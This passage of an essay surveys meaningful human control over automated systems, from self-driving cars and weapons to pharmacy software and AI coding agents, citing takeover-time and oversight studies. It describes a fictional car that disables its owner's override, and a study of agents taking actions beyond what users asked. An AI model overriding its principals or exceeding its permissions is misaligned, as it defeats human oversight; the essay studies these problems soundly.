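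Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time, and the company argued that he had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. The car would have responded to his proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it failed to respond to his wish to arrive alive, because it could not detect the lorry or recognise that he was in no position to intervene. If it had recognised that he could not intervene, it might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. They call this a control gap. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control, and that better automation can sometimes provide it.

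One of their fictional drivers, John, has a car that obeys a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. Late at night he passes an accident and does not want to stop. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but neither responds, and a voice tells him to get out and help. The car has disabled his override to follow the legal duty to rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for such cars, but by their account John's car could be under meaningful human control even though John cannot control it.

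*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. Instead she gives the agent rules and values and specifies when it must refer a message to her, and later she reads its logs and revises her instructions. Between revisions she may never intervene. The agent might draft every reply competently and still neglect her wider commitment to keep unpublished work confidential. She might not notice this by reading the replies one at a time, because each is harmless on its own.

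### What counts as a reason

Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks this literature confuses two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is the reason for which someone acts, which on a standard view is a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If a driver pulls out to overtake because she believes the road is clear, she has a motivating reason to overtake. If a lorry is coming, she also has a strong normative reason not to. A car that tracked her motivating reason would pull out, while one that tracked normative reasons would stay in its lane.

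He argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are about normative reasons. An addict who takes a drug acts on her own desires, so she has motivating reasons. But these theories excuse her because she cannot respond to the normative reasons she has to stop.

This is a problem for the idea that tracking tells us who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason, which is to produce the most happiness. Any reason for the operator is then equally a reason for the designer, so a system that tracks it tracks both of them equally. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could reject such moral theories, though many people hold them. They could return to motivating reasons and find another justification for doing so. Or they could let the tracing condition alone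 determine who is responsible, which is the option he prefers.

His proposal also deals better with the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. Her weapon follows her motives but hardly responds to the normative reasons against killing civilians, so it seems odd to say it tracks the relevant moral reasons. If tracing settles responsibility, we can deny that the weapon meets the tracking condition and still blame her.

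Another gap is that the relevant reasons, properly weighed, may not favour any one action (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). For example, there might be equally good reasons for a car behind a slow tractor to wait and to take another road. If so, neither choice is an error for the driver to correct, and we learn little about control from whether the driver overrides the car.

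### Making the conditions usable

Tracking and tracing are philosophical conditions, too abstract for an engineer to build a car from. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work on weapons, driving and healthcare and derives a procedure from it. The engineer first lists the parts of the system, from the machine and its user to the manufacturer, the regulator and society. The engineer then asks who can influence the machine, by what route, and whether they have the knowledge and ability to do so.

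Calvert words the tracing condition more strictly than the 2018 definition, which mentions only understanding. His version requires knowledgeable and capable people "with the ability to act". He also adds redundancy, which he says the theory had so far left out. An example is a remote supervisor who can step in if the driver and the car both fail. He finds tracking harder to include because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons separately for each system.

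His procedure also includes asking how control can improve. Designers and regulators can change the software or retrain the user, and users can learn from experience. But experience can do little to improve the control of an operator who never intervenes. She may learn a lot about how the machine normally behaves, but she gets no practice in taking over from it.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure meaningful human control directly. They had 24 people in a driving simulator overtake traffic on a country road with automated steering. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. In four of these trials the driver and the automation steered together, and in the other four the automation yielded whenever the driver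 turned the wheel firmly enough. After each trial the drivers rated, among other things, how much control they had and how well the car understood their intentions. The harder the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions.

George and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence for their method. Their participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36, who had been told to expect failures and met one in every automated trial, each lasting under two minutes. Those conditions are very different from months of faultless driving. People can also feel in control when they are not, so Helen, the instructor whose brake pedal was disconnected without her knowledge, would have rated her control highly.

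### A safety driver who has not touched the wheel for months

Suppose a company tests automated cars in a city, and a safety driver called Nadia sits behind the wheel of one for six hours a day. She last touched the wheel seven months ago, and the car has had no accidents.

For the tracking condition to hold, the car has to brake for people because they are people. Its software may instead have learned to recognise road workers by their orange jackets. It would then brake for every worker wearing one, just as the wolf program got every picture right, but it might not brake for a worker who had taken his jacket off on a hot day. Seven months of good driving cannot rule this out if every worker the car met wore a jacket. The car must also respond to more distal reasons, such as the traffic laws and the passengers' wish to arrive safely. If it depends on Nadia in an emergency, it should be able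 to detect that she is not watching and slow down.

Tracking requires more of Nadia the more the company relies on her. If the car can deal with everything that happens on its permitted streets, including its own breakdowns, the system may meet the condition while she does a crossword, and she is then really a passenger. If the company counts on her to spot the worker without a jacket, she is part of the mechanism. Whether she notices him and turns the wheel must then depend on whether he is there, and she must really be able to override the car.

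The company has to keep the car on streets it can handle and withdraw it when someone finds a fault. If the managers would send the car out in thick fog rather than fall behind schedule, it may respond well to traffic while the larger system fails to respond to the reasons to keep the car in the garage.

The tracing condition needs at least one suitable person, who could be Nadia. Kozlovski discusses a test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and says that arbitrarily naming the safety driver as responsible does not satisfy the condition. A safety driver needs the physical and mental training for the role, and the system must make it feasible for her to act. Nadia would have to know about the jackets and that seven quiet months may have slowed her reactions. She would also have to understand that people may hold her responsible for what the car does. And the car would have to turn when she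 turned the wheel. A technician can test this for her in the garage, just as someone checks the pilot's equipment for him.

The suitable person could also be Omar, the company's head of safety. He would have to know the car's limits, accept that others may hold him responsible for it, and, on Calvert's stricter wording, have the power to take it off the road. He could find out about the jackets only if the car recorded what it detected.

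The company could fail the tracing condition even if none of its employees is careless. Its engineers may know that the car misses workers without jackets but assume that Nadia will see them, while Nadia, who knows she is responsible for the car, may assume that it sees everyone. To meet the condition, the company has to make sure that at least one person both knows what the car misses and knows that they are responsible for it.

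### When nobody could act at the time

If Omar meets the tracing condition and the car tracks the relevant reasons well enough overall, the car is under meaningful human control even while Nadia is asleep. Now suppose the worker without a jacket steps into the road. The car does not brake, Nadia does not wake, and Omar is in a meeting across the city. It seems strange to say that the car was under human control when no human could have stopped it. Herrmann takes the opposite view, that the powers to review and to intervene are inseparable and that a person has to be able to react on seeing something go wrong.

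Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing requires that there always be people "capable and motivated" to take active steps to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. Omar can take such steps on Monday for a car that will be on the road on Tuesday. They could add that a human who must act at the last moment often provides little protection, which is why a pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system. Requiring someone who is able to act at the time might just put a person in the seat who could do nothing useful.

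This reply is convincing for dangers that Omar could have foreseen. It is weaker for a fault that nobody has thought of, because he cannot prepare for it and a person on the spot might still notice something wrong. Later authors in the same tradition partly accept this objection. George and colleagues describe an ideal in which the system tracks human reasons within defined conditions and properly hands control to people when it leaves those conditions. Baum and colleagues intend their advance instructions to complement real-time intervention, not replace it. Both proposals need someone who can act when the system hands over control.

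The account shows that a person can have control without being able to override the system at the time, and this kind of control is more sensible for many systems. But a regulator who hears that a car is under meaningful human control may assume that someone could stop it. If the company's safety case includes a driver who would catch the car's mistakes, Omar's understanding does not make up for a driver who would miss them.

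### The moral crumple zone

After the accident, reporters ask who was driving. The company can say that Nadia was in the driving seat, that her contract required her to watch the road, and that she had a steering wheel. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone gives way in a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

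*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on programs that write and change software, describes the same pattern. Responsibility "has followed proximity rather than control" if a person lacked the authority to halt an action, the relevant information, the tools to change the action or the time to intervene. Blaming Nadia does not mean that anyone could have prevented the failure. It does not help with the next failure either, because the company can replace her without changing the jackets.

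George and colleagues point out that drivers of partly automated cars remain legally responsible, while the cars' design wears down the attention drivers need to supervise them. Manufacturers often use disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility. A driver may learn from a disclaimer that others will hold her responsible, which is half of what tracing requires, but she will not learn from it what the car will miss.

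A rarely used override makes it particularly easy to turn someone into a crumple zone. While the car drives well, the company only has to pay Nadia's wages, and nobody has to find out whether she could stop it. Her seven months without touching the wheel make the car look good until there is an accident, when the company can cite them as evidence that she was not paying attention.

The term does not excuse every operator who gets the blame. If Nadia had proper training, reasonable shifts and a car that responded to the steering wheel, and she fell asleep because she had stayed up all night playing cards, her responsibility traces back to that choice, just as the drunk driver's traces back to his drinking. Omar may be responsible as well.

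Kozlovski distinguishes being *accountable*, which makes someone a proper target of blame, from being *answerable*, which means being in a position to explain or justify what happened. Nadia may be the only one who can say what she saw before the crash, but that does not make her the right person to justify putting the car on that street. Baum and colleagues would ask for that justification from whoever set the terms on which the system operates, even if that person was not at fault, because they had the earlier chance to take precautions. Omar or his managers would then have to explain why they sent out a car that could not recognise a man without his jacket.

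## Judging every decision or standing ready to step in

Nadia's company asked her to watch the car and take the wheel if something went wrong. It could hardly have asked her to approve every turn before the car made it. A hospital can choose either arrangement for Ruth.

Rules about human control usually require either *per-decision judgment* or *standing readiness*. Under per-decision judgment, a human is "in the loop" and must assess each consequential decision before it takes effect. Under standing readiness, she is "on the loop" and must monitor the system and be able to step in, but need not approve each decision.

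The two requirements define failure differently. Suppose a correct order for antibiotics crosses Ruth's screen while she is helping a colleague find a file. She is two steps from the button, and an alarm would have brought her back in time. The hospital has met the standing readiness requirement but broken the per-decision judgment requirement, because nobody assessed the order, even though the dose was right. On another afternoon, Ruth reads every order, but the link to the cabinet is down. The hospital has been in breach of standing readiness since the link failed, even if no order needed holding.

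The requirements also differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If Ruth faints while the software is waiting for her approval, the orders pile up and the wards complain, but if she faints while monitoring, the orders keep going out. An employer can at least count missing approvals, whereas Martin's inability to step in never appeared in his log.

### The case for judging each decision

Campaigners have pressed hardest for human judgment on each decision when the decision is to kill someone. The British group Article 36, which made "meaningful human control" a slogan in 2013, meant control over individual attacks. Wood (2026) reports in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that Human Rights Watch also asks for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

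*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives three reasons for keeping people involved in choosing targets. One is that machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still make some that any competent soldier would have avoided. A person who looks at the target might catch those.

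Amoroso and Tamburrini also want someone to be answerable in court. International criminal law punishes individuals who acted with intent or knowledge. If a weapon picks its own target and does something bizarre, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each be able to claim that they could not have foreseen it, so no one could be convicted of the war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't think compensation from the state can replace a conviction, because a conviction also declares that the act was wrong.

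Amoroso and Tamburrini's remaining reason is human dignity. They follow the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful to kill a person when nobody has decided that this person should die. Susanne Burri replies that an algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. They answer that Burri reduces a decision about a life to a check that the target is legitimate. More accurate and predictable weapons would weaken the arguments from error and responsibility, but not the argument from dignity.

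Similar arguments apply outside war. Suppose software stops a woman's benefits because her record resembles those of people who committed fraud. The software's average accuracy doesn't help her if she did nothing wrong, and she can reasonably ask for a person to consider her case. Herrmann worries about automated fraud detection that harms people with a particular characteristic, such as dual citizenship, and he expects humans to decide better when the information is ambiguous or incomplete. But he asks only that people stand ready to veto such decisions rather than judge each one.

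### The case for stepping back

Another reason Herrmann wants interventions to be rare is that human attention is limited. He expects people to live and work with many automated processes at once, as in a house full of smart devices, without the time or capacity to oversee each in detail.

Some decisions also happen too fast for a person to judge each one. Wood points out that a rule requiring direct human control over individual attacks would forbid anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It could also forbid a shell that splits into several warheads with separate targets, if each strike counted as an attack. In the law of war, an "attack" can be a larger operation made up of many strikes. So whether a person has judged every decision depends on how we divide the work into decisions. If Ruth approves a ward's forty morning orders with one signature, the hospital could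 record that as one judgment or as forty.

Wood goes further and argues that nobody needs to be able to step in after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out only at night, when farmers are asleep. She can also limit its range, its explosives and the time before it switches itself off. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop.

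This position differs from standing readiness because no one can recall the weapon. It also requires less than the tracking condition. Wood's thermostat keeps his office at the temperature he set, even when a visitor with a medical condition needs the room warmer. The thermostat does not respond to that moral reason, but Wood thinks he still controls it and has simply forgotten his visitor.

Wood's most interesting argument is about people who do approve each decision. Military staff increasingly use software that recommends targets. An analyst who defers to the recommendations has handed over her judgment, even if she confirms every strike. Because the software gives its answer first, it also influences any thinking she does afterwards. Wood calls such software *will-offloading*. The anti-tank weapon is *will-extending*, because the commander who plans where and when to send it has had to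 think through the whole engagement. On this view, people can have less control over a system when they approve its every decision than over one that nobody supervises.

Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith, understand the weapon's limits and do not use weapons that go on learning in the field. Even then, his idea of control requires rather little. He holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but is using it negligently. That may be enough for a court to convict the shooter, but it does not keep the people living nearby safe.

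A plan can also go out of date after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. An enemy could move a radar next to a school during that time. Wood notes that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, but much more can change in nine hours.

### A graded rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

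1. A human selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that humans defined, with no further human involvement.

At the first three levels a person judges each decision, at the fourth a person stands ready to step in, and at the fifth people set the controls beforehand, as Wood describes. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the two strictest levels the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles could operate at level 4. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people chose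 during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.

They rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a human is really choosing the target. They count an attack as the commander's if she fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They don't extend this to a missile that searches a designated area for something to hit. The British Brimstone missile originally worked only this way. That did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

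The default matters most when states disagree. Under this scheme, a deadlock over an exception leaves the strict rule in force, so a government that wants a looser rule has to persuade the others. The scheme could also work at a pharmacy. Suppose 40 of Ruth's 500 daily orders are for drugs that can easily kill, and she spends five minutes approving each of those. That takes three hours and twenty minutes, leaving more than half of an eight-hour day to watch the rest. But someone has to sort the orders, and if the software does it and mislabels a blood thinner as a vitamin, a dangerous order will get only the lighter check.

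### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act mostly requires overseers to be ready to step in. Under Article 14, once the duties for high-risk systems apply, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system, but they need not approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

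The United States Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, which Wood quotes, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level as a judgment about each target, and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also requires clear procedures for switching a system on and off. Amoroso and Tamburrini praised the earlier version's separate rules for different uses but noted that senior officials could waive them.

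No treaty settles the question. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group has no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before.

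The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default would need the same consensus before it could put any pressure on reluctant states. They mention that its supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did.

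The experts' 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Defenders of either requirement could agree to this wording because it leaves open what they disagree about, which is what kind of control is appropriate.

### Less than a minute for each decision

If Ruth's hospital works twenty days a month, her 10,000 monthly orders come to 500 a day. If she judges every one in an eight-hour day, she has 57.6 seconds for each without breaks, or 50.4 seconds with an hour of breaks.

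The average is also misleading because the orders differ. Suppose one in twenty needs a ten-minute call to the ward. Those 25 calls take just over four hours, leaving 29 seconds for each of the other 475 orders. Ruth may manage that for a common antibiotic, but she will have more trouble if she has to look up a patient's kidney function. The time pressure also gives her a reason not to call the ward.

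The hospital could hire more people. If a proper check takes three minutes, 500 checks take 25 hours, or slightly more than a full day's work for three pharmacists. The hospital can have every order judged if it pays for the staff, but the automation then saves much less labour than expected. If it keeps the rule without paying for the staff, reviewers may approve orders without properly checking them. At two seconds a click, Martin could approve the whole day's orders in 17 minutes, and his log would show perfect compliance.

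Ruth could miss a pattern, like the head of the research group who reads her agent's replies one at a time. If the software gives every patient on one ward slightly too much of a drug, someone who doesn't have to approve decisions might spend the morning comparing wards and notice.

### Too early or too late

Someone who stands ready to step in doesn't need time to judge every decision, because they leave routine ones alone. Managers have long called this *management by exception*. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor advised that managers see only condensed reports, with an assistant pointing out whatever was unusually good or bad. In the 1990s aviation planners proposed a similar system called "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and air traffic controllers would step in only when necessary.

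No such airspace existed, so in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) simulated a failure in it. They prepared four working controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher with invented pages from future rule books, then brought them together in front of a map and a still radar picture. In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing. One aircraft reported that it was starting to climb, and then its radio and altitude reporting failed. The group did not know how high it was, or whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

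One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would cause a scramble and might use twice the space needed. They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not listen to them all. Controlling only the leading aircraft would leave the ones behind free to do something unexpected. A general warning would not have helped much, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the pilots could see the danger better on their own displays.

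Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many, with little evidence to justify it. If she waits, she learns which aircraft are in danger, but by then the situation is getting worse and she has time to instruct only a few. The other failures they simulated, including storms and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same conflict.

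These controllers were awake, skilled and willing to act, but they still could not agree whether to intervene. Dekker and Woods distinguish an *anomaly*, which is a disturbance in the process, from an *exception*, which is a judgment that the people or machines in charge are not handling the disturbance well. A silent aircraft is plainly an anomaly, but it was much harder to tell whether the pilots around it could cope.

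The dilemma remains with an alarm, because someone has to set its threshold. If the alarm sounds early, it will often report conflicts that would have resolved themselves, and if it sounds late, the controller has to take over in the middle of the trouble. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having, so that the supervisor can look into the problem before the machine reaches its limit.

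It is also hard to learn from experience when to step in, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. Dekker and Woods suspect that controllers would step in sooner after a close call, drift back towards waiting, and then have another close call. Herrmann describes an operator at an industrial plant who avoids this problem. Her software warns that a pump is about to fail, and she ignores the warning to find out whether it is right, with a spare pump ready. She can run this experiment because a broken pump does little harm, whereas a collision does a lot.

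The study was small, and the participants were new to the rules. Dekker and Woods believe that training would help only a little, but a study of first-time users cannot establish that. On the other hand, the participants had no time limit, and real controllers would have had one.

The double bind is worst where stepping in can do harm and evidence of a problem emerges slowly. Ruth's work is easier in both respects. She can see a tenfold overdose as soon as the order appears, and holding an order for two minutes while she calls the ward rarely hurts anyone, so she can act on a suspicion.

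### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents can often choose between the two requirements in a settings menu. The agent writes code, runs commands and changes files, and it can either ask before each action or go ahead while the programmer watches. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, make this choice.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40 per cent among users with 750 or more sessions. It also shows interruptions becoming more common with experience, from 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent. The Decoder treats this increase of four percentage points as small, although the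 rate nearly doubles.

Counting only approvals can understate how much experienced users supervise. Suppose a programmer, Priya, starts with the default settings, under which the agent asks before each action. In one day it asks 200 times and she refuses six requests. She never interrupts it, because she can object whenever it asks. A year later she lets it run, watches the screen and stops it six times in a day. Her approvals have fallen from 194 to zero, but she corrects the agent just as often, now by standing ready to step in instead of judging each action.

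The same figures could also be consistent with worse oversight. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, so they could interrupt it more often and still miss a larger share of its errors. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many interruptions were necessary, which neither rate measures.

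*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, gives a somewhat different picture. It reports interruption rates of 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, stable over time, but after about 46 per cent of prompts, users also sent a correction once the agent had finished its turn. In total, they interrupted or pushed back on 50.2 per cent of prompts, so counting only interruptions would miss most of their objections.

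But frequent corrections did not guarantee safe code. Users who left all the writing to the agent pushed back about as often as in other sessions, yet their sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand added lines, compared with 0.12 for code that humans wrote alone. These users may have corrected what the program did without checking its security, or they may have been less experienced programmers.

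People can also supervise an agent before it starts or after it stops. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable for code that can be restored to an earlier version, but not for an email the agent has already sent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore recommends ways to undo an agent's actions and a graded rule much like Amoroso and Tamburrini's: low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval, and some are forbidden. Most developers in that study found supervision demanding even when their workload had fallen. The study proposes, as a hypothesis for later work, that this strain leads them to approve code they do not fully understand.

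People might judge more carefully if they had fewer decisions to approve. Yan (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another left the reviewing to a model. The third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for reading private information.

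The people who approved every action still let through about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far, although they had only 18 decisions to make. The group with rules got fewer requests, 10.9 on average, but let through about 60 per cent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and a person approved the other 133. The designs differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say why this group approved more, but getting fewer requests did not make them stricter.

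## Whether people can take over after long inactivity

Ruth can spot a tenfold overdose because she spent years checking doses by hand before the software arrived. Suppose she then watches the software for ten years, and almost every order is right. She will still have the override button and permission to use it, but she may no longer notice a wrong dose, or may notice it and be unsure what to do. People's ability to override a system can weaken without any visible sign, even when their employer has tested the button and found that it works.

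The classic argument that people's ability to take over weakens with inactivity comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. The operator then has to watch for failures and take over when one happens. Failures usually call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having had less practice.

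Bainbridge's argument covers three losses. Attention fades within minutes or hours of watching something that hardly changes. Knowledge of the current situation, which researchers call *situation awareness*, lapses while the machine is running the task. Skill decays over months or years. A rest can restore attention, and a few minutes of looking around can restore situation awareness, but a lost skill needs retraining.

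### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She relied on experiments by Norman Mackworth, whose subjects watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong. But Mackworth's pointer made about a dozen double jumps every half hour, while Ruth has been waiting years for an overdose.

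Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. Someone must then notice if the alarm fails, but people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People also miss rare things while they are actively looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. They had learned to give up sooner when tools were rare, because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

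Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

These volunteers had to judge every picture, so their task was closer to approving each decision than to standing by to intervene. We can't infer Ruth's miss rate from the experiment, because the overdoses she checks for are at least a hundred times rarer than its rarest tools. But the results suggest that requiring her to look at every order would not be enough to make her notice the bad one.

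### Catching up with the situation

An operator who notices a problem still has to work out what is happening. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand keep in mind a set of predictions and decisions about its present state. Some arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has to act with much less of this knowledge. Ruth can judge most orders from one screen, so the problem is smaller for her than for Nadia, the safety driver, who needs to know what is beside and behind the car before she swerves.

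Researchers have timed drivers in a great many takeover experiments. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval from a request, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies supplied 520 average times, which ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Some conditions made a large difference:

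| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time available instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. A slow takeover isn't always bad, because drivers with time to spare use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

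These averages are probably too optimistic as a guide to long inactivity. Only five of the studies used real cars. In 92 of them, the same people drove under several conditions, so many drivers were no longer surprised. The averages also leave out cases where the driver never reacted. Zhang and colleagues thought that how long the car had been driving itself was likely to matter, but they could not analyse it because many studies did not report it.

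Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, timed 26 drivers who were under no pressure as they took over a simulated car when it prompted them. Before each prompt, the drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range of times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at 70 miles an hour, which is about 60 to 800 metres of road. Drivers with a newspaper were slower and varied more. But the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the slowest driver had been idle for less than a minute. The experiment shows how much people's take-over times differ, but it tells us almost nothing about how seven quiet months would affect Nadia.

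*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some drivers typically take much longer than the rest to take over. A car that allows only enough time for the average driver therefore gives many others too little. Experimenters have often given distracted drivers seven seconds, which some researchers now consider too short. But takeovers outside the laboratory are not always slower. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four vehicle manufacturers reported.

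### From touching the wheel to driving well

At 110 km/h, a car covers about 92 metres in three seconds. A driver who turns the wheel after three seconds has taken over by the usual definition, but she may not be driving well yet. In the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, some quick responses were dangerous because drivers who had little time or a lot on their minds braked or steered too hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which some drivers braked but could then do nothing more to prevent a collision. Other researchers found it almost impossible for drivers to regain stable control in some situations, and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking them.

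Recent data from real roads are consistent with this. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 people whose cars steered and kept their speed while the driver supervised. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

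This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. A car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the automation would have done in those seconds. Drivers also often reacted early. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they began before the automation switched off. They averaged about 45 recorded takeovers each, which gave them far more practice than Nadia. If the danger still often peaked after they took over, a driver who has not touched the wheel for months needs at least as much room.

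Most takeover experiments begin with a request to take over, but a real car may not make one. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two cars with driver assistance on a closed track under the conditions of two real accidents, one on a sharp curve and one at a construction site. Neither car asked the driver to take over. In both original accidents, the car had given no warning and the driver had relied on it too much. Li and colleagues report that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over speed control and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. These figures come from two experienced drivers who knew the test procedure, so they are weak evidence of how long a driver taken by surprise would need.

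### Skills of the hand and skills of thought

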